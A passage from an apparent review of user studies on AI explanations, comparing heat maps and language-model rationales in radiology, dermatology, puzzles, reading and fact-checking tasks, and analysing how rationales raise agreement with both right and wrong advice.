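Earlier studies of imperfect advice mostly examined what happens when the advice is wrong. Kayser and colleagues also considered whether the explanation is wrong. Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggested finding was present, and the majority verdict determined whether the advice was right. They also rated the clinical correctness of every heat map, every rationale and every pair of the two on a scale from 1 to 7. If the advice was right, they rated how correctly the explanation accounted for it. If the advice was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed to X-ray features that would be relevant to the suggested finding.

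Correctness in this sense differs from faithfulness, because a sentence can describe the X-ray accurately and still misrepresent how the model chose its label. It also differs from plausibility, because a convincing sentence can contain medical errors. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a lower-rated and a higher-rated half, which gives four kinds of case:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
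|---|---|---|
| Explanation rated low | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation rated high | Misleading | Convincing |

In one case, the model wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs). The explanations still received high ratings, and participants were more likely to accept the wrong advice when they saw an explanation. An explanation could be rated highly because it pointed to a real shadow that bleeding might produce, even though this patient's shadow had another cause.

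### What helped and what misled

Over all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared only when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases by the correctness of the advice and the explanation. For this they fitted a statistical model, in which *p* is the probability that a participant judges a case correctly:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + advice + format + format × advice + format × correctness + format × correctness × advice + participant + image

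Each term on the right raises or lowers *p*. The last two account for differences in readers' skill and in the difficulty of the X-rays. With the multiplied terms, a medically correct explanation can help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong, and the size of these effects can differ by format. The table gives differences in predicted accuracy in percentage points, uncorrected for multiple comparisons.

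| Cases | Differences in accuracy |
|---|---|
| All wrong advice | Rationale 6.2 below heat map and 7.3 below both together |
| Misleading | Rationale 10.1 below no explanation |
| Confusing | Rationale 6.6 above heat map and 5.7 above both together |
| Revealing and convincing | Both together 6.3 above no explanation, 7.1 above rationale and 4.5 above heat map |
| Misleading and confusing | Heat map 4.9 below no explanation; both together 3.9 below (narrowly missing significance) |

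The results in the first three rows have a common cause, which is that people agreed with the advice more often when it came with a rationale (67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions). Extra agreement lowers accuracy when the advice is wrong and raises it when the advice is right but poorly explained. Kayser and colleagues call this over-reliance, which is accurate for the wrong advice. But the rationales made people more likely to agree in general, and with advice that was right 70% of the time, the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

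The combination did best when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants could use the text and the heat map together to tell more often whether the model was right. A hospital couldn't show the combination only in such cases, because it would need the radiologists' verdict to identify them. If it showed the combination every time, it would also do so in the misleading and confusing cases, in which people seem to do better with no explanation.

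This also means that more medically correct explanations would not always help, since a better description of the shadow makes wrong advice about bleeding harder to reject. Participants needed explanations that looked good when the advice was right and bad when it was wrong, like the heat maps in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment that mark punctuation whenever the model makes a mistake.

With 20 comparisons and no real effects, one would on average pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. Kayser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. They write in the appendix that some effects were then no longer significant, and they name only one that still was, the benefit of the combination when explanation and advice were both right or both wrong. This experiment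 alone gives weaker support for the paper's most prominent message, its warning about rationales.

The participants' preferences were much clearer. When they ranked the four conditions afterwards, rationales had the best average rank (1.85), followed by the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps (3.11). They also estimated that the "model" with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with rationales, although the two gave equally accurate advice. Participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a case without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map and about 43 with a rationale or both.

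Participants' ratings of individual explanations were more informative than their overall preferences. They rated explanations as more useful in cases they judged correctly. When they rightly rejected the advice, they found heat maps more useful the less correct the maps were, but this was not true of rationales. A heat map is obviously suspect when it colours a medically irrelevant part of the X-ray, whereas a rationale with the wrong content can still sound plausible.

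### Readers who cannot check the reason

Kayser's participants could at least compare a sentence with the X-ray. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that people without medical training are in a worse position. In the study, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They judged each photograph with and without advice from a classifier, which was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some people saw only the advice and the model's confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same label, or a text by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The table shows how the advice changed accuracy, in percentage points.

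| Shown with the advice | When the advice was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every addition made people follow the advice more, and text had the largest effect in both directions. The text led overall because the advice was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare advice, it added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a classifier with accuracy *q*, the text would break even where

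4.8*q* = 6.5(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 0.58. By average accuracy alone, then, persuasive text is a good thing whenever the classifier is right much more than 58% of the time. This is a crude way to count, because a missed melanoma is far worse than a false alarm. The differences in overall accuracy between the four versions were also not statistically significant, although text did significantly more harm than the bare advice when the classifier was wrong.

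GPT-4V was justifying diagnoses made by a separate classifier. When the classifier called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that it rarely invented features and more often cited real diagnostic criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. According to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT IMES article about the same research, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

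Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, with or without text, and the researchers attribute this to expertise. But the doctors named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy could not fall much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the effect of expertise. A larger share of the students than of the doctors was fully deferential, meaning right only when the advice was right. Still, the fully deferential share of doctors was 19 points higher when they saw the advice and text before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first.

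Expertise also mattered in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), in which 136 people identified bird species with the help of advice and written rationales. Some of the rationales were deliberately wrong for the bird in the picture. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the incorrect explanations made people less accurate and affected non-experts most. An ornithologist who reads about a red crown and sees a black one can ignore the sentence and still consider the advice. Someone who doesn't know which features matter may reject good advice because of a bad sentence, or look for the wrong feature.

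Those cases resemble the confusing ones in the X-ray study, where correct advice comes with a poor explanation. Kayser and colleagues point out that Morrison's experiment treated explanations as either correct or incorrect and didn't define correctness for explanations of wrong advice. It therefore had no equivalent of the misleading cases, where a rationale is most dangerous.

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026), people identified dog breeds using Grad-CAM maps, either alone or with a narrative written by GPT-4o. The narratives made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but no more accurate overall. They also made people more likely to accept wrong predictions.

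This seems to contradict the X-ray study, where the combination did slightly better than heat maps alone when the advice was wrong. One possible reason is that Kayser's participants could read an X-ray well enough to notice when the text and the map disagreed, while most people can't tell whether a narrative about a dog's muzzle fits the breed. Another is that GPT-4o produces fluent general prose, whereas Kayser's generator imitated radiology reports, including their hedges. Neither experiment varied the participants and the text generator separately, so we can't tell which matters more.

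The parts of a combined explanation can also be more closely connected to the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that looks for recognised characteristics of melanoma and diagnoses it only if at least two are present. The text names the characteristics found, and outlines on the image show where they are. The listed reasons therefore determine the diagnosis, although how the network detects each characteristic is unexplained. The 116 clinicians in the study worked first without help, then with the diagnoses, then with the explanations as well. Their trust and confidence rose, but everyone saw the explanations last, so practice and familiarity may have contributed. Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy, as Naiseh's narratives show.

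### What people get from heat maps alone

Heat maps were the least popular format in the X-ray study, and studies of everyday pictures suggest this dislike is partly deserved. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a classifier's label for a picture was right. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images with that label. Some pictures had small alterations designed to fool the classifier.

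With pictures of many kinds of things, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with similar images. With dog breeds, the figures were 61.7%, 60.6% and 57.2%, in the same order. Grad-CAM made almost no difference in either task. Similar images helped with the varied pictures but hurt with dog breeds, probably because closely related breeds look alike to most people.

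Nguyen and colleagues showed one group heat maps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and uses no information from the classifier. This group scored 72.1% on general pictures and 61.7% on dogs, about as well as the Grad-CAM group. The researchers also estimated accuracy on unaltered pictures in their natural proportions. The classifier alone reached 80.8%, people with confidence scores 84.8%, and people with heat maps up to 88.8%. Heat maps helped there, including those made without the classifier, so some of the benefit may come from drawing people's eyes to the object.

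Deciding whether a label is right doesn't require any understanding of the model, since someone who recognises a lorikeet can do it unaided. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore tested whether heat maps teach people to predict a model's answers, right or wrong. Participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. They saw heat maps only while studying, so a map couldn't give away an answer during the test. The measure of usefulness after *K* examples is a ratio:

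usefulness = accuracy after studying with heat maps / accuracy after studying without them

A value of 1 means that people learned nothing from the maps. About 240 people took part in each of three tasks. In the first, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily distinguish. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives averages over the three rounds, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement.

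| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Here the information about the model did matter, since maps unrelated to the model did not help. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the husky model correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. This agrees with earlier evidence that heat maps are good at revealing a cue that has a visible location. But no method was best throughout, and none of the six that Colin and colleagues tried helped with the foxes.

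They examined three possible reasons for the failure. The first was faithfulness, measured by deleting the highlighted pixels, but the fox maps were not notably less faithful than the others. Where heat maps did help, the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The fox maps were also not noticeably more complicated. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. If the maps for a kit fox and a red fox both highlight the ears, the viewer knows to look at the ears but not which feature to compare, such as their width, point or colour.

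Colin and colleagues provide perhaps the best experimental support for the argument that heat maps leave out something people need. A phrase such as "because the ears are large" could supply the missing information, but they didn't test any sentences, so the support is indirect.

### Whether a truer heat map helps

The weak link between faithfulness and usefulness is surprising, since people ought to learn the wrong rule from a map that misrepresents the model. But the maps Colin and colleagues compared also differed in sharpness and detail, and people may have used the clearer ones better even if they were less accurate. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in March 2026 by constructing the heat maps themselves.

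The researchers used line charts of artificial data instead of pictures, so that participants couldn't rely on general knowledge. A simulated model sorted the charts into two classes according to the pattern in one stretch of each line. Because the researchers had written the rule, they knew which stretch mattered and could make heat maps that overlapped it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. A "correct" map here is one that is true to the model, whereas in the X-ray study "correct" meant medically correct. Each of the 200 participants saw maps at only one of these overlap levels. They practised on 20 charts, learning the model's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more with the maps but without feedback.

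People made worse predictions with maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So accuracy matters, but equal gains in accuracy probably don't help equally, and a small gain on a faithfulness test may make no difference to users. The errors reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect maps, only some participants predicted the model much better than chance.

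Some participants predicted the model's answers well but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what it had used. This is a problem for using simulatability to measure understanding, because they had learned to anticipate the model without knowing its rule. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the maps were fully correct, and the maps people get are usually flawed.

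The result may not carry over directly to photographs, because people can use their knowledge of familiar objects to interpret a photograph but not a chart of artificial data. For example, a map that overlaps 70% of a dog may still make it clear that the model used the dog, because people know where a dog begins and ends.

### Better explanations or better systems

An experiment that compares one system's rationales with one system's heat maps can't show on its own that sentences mislead people more than pictures do. Kayser and colleagues carefully controlled the advice but not the quality of the explanations. The radiologists generally rated the heat maps as more correct than the rationales, so a better text generator might have changed the result. The language model's prompt matters too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have encouraged GPT-4V to sound confident, and a prompt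 that asked for evidence against the diagnosis might have made people less deferential.

The language models in these experiments also date from 2024 or earlier. A stronger model would probably give better advice, so extra agreement with it would do less harm on average. But it might also write better justifications for its remaining mistakes, and in the X-ray study, rationales did the most harm when the model was wrong.

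A recent experiment shows how easily the effect of a better system can be mistaken for the effect of a better explanation format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation. The researchers call this last format "chain-of-thought", but in their published example GPT-4 states the diagnosis before its reasons, so the format is closer to an ordinary self-explanation.

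The step-by-step group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the group without help, 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group and 9.7 points higher than the list group. But asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases when it explained step by step and 75% when it gave a short answer, a difference of one case out of 20. The first diagnosis on its lists was right in 65% of cases. The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations therefore also received somewhat more accurate advice.

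Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of GPT-4's correctness. The step-by-step format still outperformed the other two in a statistical analysis that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the format no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases in which GPT-4's help made the most difference, and a modest benefit is easy to miss in a smaller set of cases.

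They conclude that written reasoning helps radiologists notice GPT-4's errors, but the evidence comes mainly from the comparison with lists. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists given lists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. The rate was 30% with step-by-step explanations and 25% to 31% with short answers.

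## Experiments with people: reasoning, question answering and fact-checking

Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasons can compare them with the scan, whether or not GPT-4 used those reasons to reach its diagnosis. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people use rationales in this way, as arguments to weigh rather than as accounts of how the model decided. A rationale is then useful if it raises assumptions, doubts and alternatives that the reader might have missed. They also suggest restricting some models to giving arguments, so that a medical system would list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

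The proposal is hard to reconcile with their condition that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on where it came from. If a rationale correctly points out that a patient's rash began before the new drug, the doctor can use that fact even if it had no influence on the model. Faithfulness matters more when readers use the rationale to judge the model, for instance by inferring that a model with sensible reasons is probably right. Most readers probably use rationales in both ways.

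Herrewijnen and colleagues ran no experiment, but their proposal implies a prediction. If people weigh rationales as arguments, rationales should help them accept the model's right answers and also reject its wrong ones. If rationales only make answers easier to believe, people will accept more of both. Accuracy alone can't separate these cases, so some experiments also report agreement, the share of the model's right answers that people accept, and error recovery, the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one. If the model is right in a share *q* of cases, then

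accuracy = *q* × agreement + (1 − *q*) × error recovery

None of the experiments below tested whether the rationales were faithful, so they provide only indirect evidence about the condition. In two of them, though, people or a different model wrote some of the rationales, so those rationales couldn't have been reports of how the answering model reached its answer.

### Visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared rationales with heat maps on RAVEN puzzles. Each puzzle shows eight panels of shapes that follow a rule, such as one more triangle in each panel of a row, and the solver picks which of eight other panels completes the set. The participants were university students from scientific and technical fields who earned money for each correct answer.

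The heat maps explained the answers of DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. A program blacked out a small square of a panel, recorded how much DCNet's score for its chosen answer changed, and moved the square along until it had covered the panel:

Δ = |score with the full panel − score with the square blacked out|

Areas where Δ was large got strong colours. This technique, occlusion sensitivity, uses neither attention nor gradients, but like them, it gives one number for each place in the picture. A rule that connects several panels isn't located in any one place.

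The rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, which chose an answer and explained it in three or four lines. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to its prompt.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the model's answer, then an explanation of it. They could change their answer each time.

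| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants' accuracy rose when they saw the model's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which didn't improve accuracy further. The explanation didn't help them notice the model's errors either. When the model was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the model was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. The experiment was small, and participants decided how to respond to the model's answer before they saw an explanation, which may have limited the explanation's effect.

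The second experiment avoided that problem by showing everything at once. Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked without the model, and the other four saw the model's answer by itself, with a rationale, with a heat map, or with the probability the model gave to each option. Each of these four groups saw six right answers and four wrong ones.

Students working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% in the four groups with a model. Those four groups did not differ significantly, so neither format clearly improved on showing the model's answer alone. Copying the model's answer every time would have given a score of 60%.

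With rationales, agreement was 84.2% and error recovery only 16.2%, little better than the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight options. With probabilities, agreement was 75.8% and recovery 37.5%, perhaps because the display also showed the model's second choice. These results fit the idea that rationales persuade people without helping them check, but the differences in recovery narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055).

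The comparison of formats is also seriously flawed because Claude supplied both the answers and the explanations in the rationale group, while DCNet supplied them in the heat-map and probability groups. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group to get six right answers and four wrong ones from each model. A difference between groups could therefore come from the format, the model or the puzzles, and differences between the models or puzzles could have cancelled out a real effect of the format.

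The highest accuracy came from a calculation that used no explanation. Cohen and colleagues took the probability group's answers and replaced them with the model's answer whenever the model's first choice was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second. This would have raised the group's accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%.

### Logic questions

The third experiment had the opposite result. Eighty students, in groups of 20, answered ten questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. For each question, they had to judge which of four statements best fit an argument. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers again chose questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong.

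| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with ChatGPT-5's rationales did better than the 60% that ChatGPT-5 scored alone, and its accuracy was significantly higher than that of every other group. By the formula, 16 points of its 24-point advantage over the bare answer (0.6 × 26.7) came from the rise in agreement with right answers, and 8 points (0.4 × 20) came from the rise in error recovery, which the argument view predicts. Without an explanation, people corrected wrong answers about as often as they would have by guessing among four options.

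Even with the rationales, people left more than half of ChatGPT-5's errors uncorrected. The statistical support for the gain in recovery is also unclear. Cohen and colleagues report the same test result, H(3) = 22.30, and the same effect size for the differences in recovery and in accuracy. One of the two results is probably a copying error, and they report comparisons between individual groups only for accuracy.

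The content of the rationales may explain part of the difference between the two tasks. For the RAVEN puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to justify the best choice. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to describe what each of the four options meant and how it related to the argument. Participants answering the logic questions could therefore compare the cases for different options, which is close to what Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend. They also got a short paraphrase of each option, which may have helped anyone who found the English difficult. The researchers required participants to know English but did not test their ability.

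The expert rationales came from an earlier study, which had adapted a commercial guide to the test. They had no connection to ChatGPT-5, so they could not be faithful to it. The earlier researchers had written the rationales for the wrong options themselves and matched their tone to that of the rationales for the right ones, which may have made the errors hard to notice. ChatGPT-5's rationales may have done better because they revealed its actual mistakes, but they also differed from the expert rationales in wording and detail, so the experiment can't show that faithfulness was the reason.

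In this experiment, rationales worked better than a bare answer. The results can't show that they work better than heat maps on verbal problems, because nobody saw a heat map. There was also no group that worked without the model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal arguments better than they suit spatial patterns, because readers have to translate a description of a pattern back into shapes. They acknowledge that the tasks also differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities. For example, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

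### Questions about a short text

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested heat maps on a reading task. Their 136 participants read passages of 125 to 175 words, each with a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Participants believed that an AI system had produced all the answers and explanations, although some came from people.

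The researchers had collected these human explanations from 40 other people, who answered questions and then either highlighted the words that supported their answer or explained it in a sentence or two. The machine answers came from BERT, and their heat maps were made with integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. People had highlighted about 15 words on average, so the machine heat maps showed only the 15 highest-scoring words.

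ChatGPT wrote the machine rationales. It received the passage, the question and BERT's answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The rationales were therefore one-sided arguments for BERT's answer and could not have been faithful to BERT's reasoning.

| Shown with the answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| *Questions used for heat maps* | |
| Nothing more | 79.2% |
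| The answer highlighted in the passage | 71.7% |
| Human heat map | 71.9% |
| LRP heat map | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| *Questions used for text* | |
| Nothing more | 72.5% |
| A sentence quoted or paraphrased from the passage | 67.5% |
| Human explanation | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT's rationale | 67.5% |

In the table, people with no explanation did about as well as those with the best explanation of either kind. The differences within each half were not significant, and each condition had only about 15 people. The two halves used different questions, so we can't compare them to tell whether text or heat maps worked better.

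Participants accepted 95% of the right answers but also 48% of the wrong ones. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", although the title given in the passage is Khagan. The LRP map highlighted "posthumously declared", which is right next to BERT's answer in the passage. A hurried reader would see that the highlighted words matched the question and might not check the rest of the passage.

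People who found the explanations more helpful did worse at judging the answers (a correlation of −0.26). Accuracy also correlated negatively with satisfaction (−0.25) and with trust in the system (−0.38). People rated the integrated gradients maps as the least helpful and took longer with them than with human maps, but judged the answers most accurately when using them. Pafla and colleagues suspect that the unhelpful maps made people read the passages more carefully, while a good explanation of a wrong answer made that answer easy to accept.

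However, half of the answers were wrong, which made distrust unusually helpful. Nearly everyone accepted the right answers, so participants differed mainly in how many of the wrong ones they noticed. If the system had been right 90% of the time and people had judged right and wrong answers as well as they did here, they would have scored about 90%, no better than someone who accepted every answer.

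The causation may also run in the other direction. Participants got no feedback and rated their trust and satisfaction after the last question. Someone who had missed all four errors would have believed the system was right eight times out of eight, and would naturally have rated it highly. Pafla and colleagues' data can't distinguish this explanation from their own.

They add that people may judge a heat map by whether it marks the words they would have marked themselves. They call this explanation confirmation bias and admit to having shown it when they inspected the maps before the study. Human highlights did seem better than integrated gradients to participants when the answer was right, but not when it was wrong.

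The human explanations suggest why text added so little. When people could explain their answers freely, 60 of their 82 explanations just quoted or paraphrased the passage. Only six clarified something or contrasted the answer with a likely wrong one. When the answer to a question is written in the passage, an explanation usually only needs to show where, and a highlight does that as well as a sentence.

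### Judging a tutor's praise

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared text explanations and highlights on the same material. Its 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's reply praised a pupil effectively, which the study's guidelines defined as praising effort rather than ability. GPT-4 judged the same replies, with 80% accuracy, and for each one it wrote a short explanation and highlighted the parts it labelled effective. GPT-4 generated these highlights as part of its own explanation, so they are not attribution scores computed from its attention or gradients.

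The table averages the results for tutors and other participants.

| Shown with the reply | Wrong when GPT-4 was wrong | Wrong when GPT-4 was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 52.6% | 23.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4's label | 70.8% | 17.0% | 72.3% |
| Label and highlights | 72.4% | 15.0% | 73.5% |
| Label and text | 77.4% | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| Label, highlights and text | 77.9% | 12.1% | 74.9% |

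Text made people follow GPT-4 significantly more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Highlights had no significant effect in either case. Neither format significantly changed overall accuracy. For text, this was because its two effects largely cancelled out. Compared with the bare label, text lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on the 20% of replies that GPT-4 misjudged and raised it by 3.5 points on the other 80%. These changes took 1.3 points off overall accuracy and added 2.8.

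People also took longer over replies with an explanation of any kind, between 10 and 13 seconds compared with about six or seven for a label alone. All the groups were less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

Expertise didn't have the benefits it had in the medical studies. The trained tutors were no better than other people at judging praise without help. They rejected more of GPT-4's advice, which helped them avoid some of its errors but made them miss more of its correct judgements. Text explanations narrowed the gap between the two groups, mostly by making the tutors more willing to follow GPT-4.

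### Predictions about incomes, grades and car prices

Two larger experiments tested rationales without heat maps, on judgements that reasoning cannot settle with certainty. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people short tables of facts. Half the participants predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half predicted whether a pupil would pass a course, using facts such as study time, absences and the parents' education. GPT-4o's predictions were right in roughly 70% of cases.

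Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chat program. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow GPT-4o more and decide less accurately.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed GPT-4o more often when they saw an explanation. The neutral explanation had the clearest effect, and the extreme one seemed to have a weaker one. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people may not have found the exaggerated text convincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. 30% of people with only the prediction and 31% with the neutral explanation were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 23% and 24% in the persuasive conditions, but this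 difference was not significant.

So a rationale without persuasive language can still increase agreement. Participants also learned the right answer after every case, which should have helped them judge how far to trust GPT-4o, but this feedback didn't make the explanations more useful on average.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a small benefit. They asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars whether the prices in German advertisements were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and technical details, and the researchers selected advertisements so that its advice was right 75% of the time.

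With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% without them, a significant increase. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, and this difference was not significant. The net effect on accuracy was

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = 2.9 points

Accuracy did improve, but Mishra and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that people learned to tell good advice from bad, because agreeing more often with a mostly correct model usually raises accuracy. Participants were right in only 62% to 67% of cases and could have done far better by always following the advice. Overall, they rejected correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

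The experiment also tested something close to Herrewijnen and colleagues' idea that models should offer people several points of view. Some participants saw three judgements from GPT-5.1, one based on the photographs, one on the technical details and one on everything together. The first two disagreed in half of the advertisements. Participants who weighed them as arguments might have looked at those cars more carefully.

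Showing people that GPT-5.1's separate judgements disagreed made almost no difference. They overrode 46.7% of the wrong advice when they could see the disagreement and 46.2% when they couldn't. Showing agreement made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was not a sign of correctness, because GPT-5.1 was right 75% of the time whether its judgements agreed or not. People seem to have treated the judgements as independent opinions, although two judgements from the same model can easily share a mistake.

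Perhaps the explanations didn't help with disagreements because each covered only its own source. One described the car's visible condition and another its specifications, and neither explained why the two judgements differed or which should count for more. Participants also had no reason to treat disagreement as a warning, because it wasn't a sign of trouble in this experiment.

### Evidence next to the explanation

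A fact-checking system can show the documents behind its verdict, so readers don't have to rely on a rationale to know what they contain. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use both documents and rationales. Each of the 208 participants looked at eight claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, they saw a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B with its certainty as a percentage, and they could click to open two evidence documents.

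One group saw no further explanation, another saw a rationale for the verdict, and a third saw a CLUE explanation of the model's uncertainty. The researchers lightly edited the explanations to give them similar structure and length. They also varied whether the verdict was right and how certain the model was.

In a pilot, five people had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers therefore set a five-minute time limit and asked people to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. This made the explanations matter more, but the experiment therefore measured whether people accepted a verdict, not whether they could correct a wrong one.

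Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, regardless of whether the verdict was right, the model was certain or they had seen an explanation. They also found the explanations helpful, particularly when the verdict was right or the model was highly certain. But they used the evidence less often when they had an explanation, and turned to it when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete.

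Relying on an explanation is partly a sensible way to save time, since a good summary of two documents makes it less necessary to read them. But a reader who only checks suspicious explanations will miss an error in one that looks sound. Warren and colleagues also found that people who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. The more trusting people were therefore the least likely to check the explanations, even though they were the most likely to need to.

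Easy access to the documents probably mattered. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, a language model's answers came with links to sources, and people opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. Having the documents in the same window removes some of the effort of opening links, but it can't settle every doubt about the sources. Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names so that familiar ones wouldn't influence people, but some participants still tried to guess how reliable each source was.

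### Can the reader check each step?

In most of these experiments, rationales increased agreement but did little to help people notice errors. The logic questions are the main exception, perhaps because text helps most where the reader can check each step. Mishra and colleagues draw on a similar idea from Fok and Weld (2024), who argue that an explanation is useful when it lets people verify the answer.

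Suppose a logic question contains the argument that an advertising campaign worked because sales rose after it. The rationale might be that one of the options describes a competitor that closed in the same month. The reader can find that option, see that it offers another cause for the rise, and decide whether it weakens the argument, all from the text of the question. But if the rationale for calling a car's price fair is that its mileage is low for its age, the reader can confirm the mileage but not whether it justifies another €1,500, because that depends on the market, which neither the advertisement nor the rationale describes. A rationale for predicting a pupil's result from study time and absences has the same limitation.

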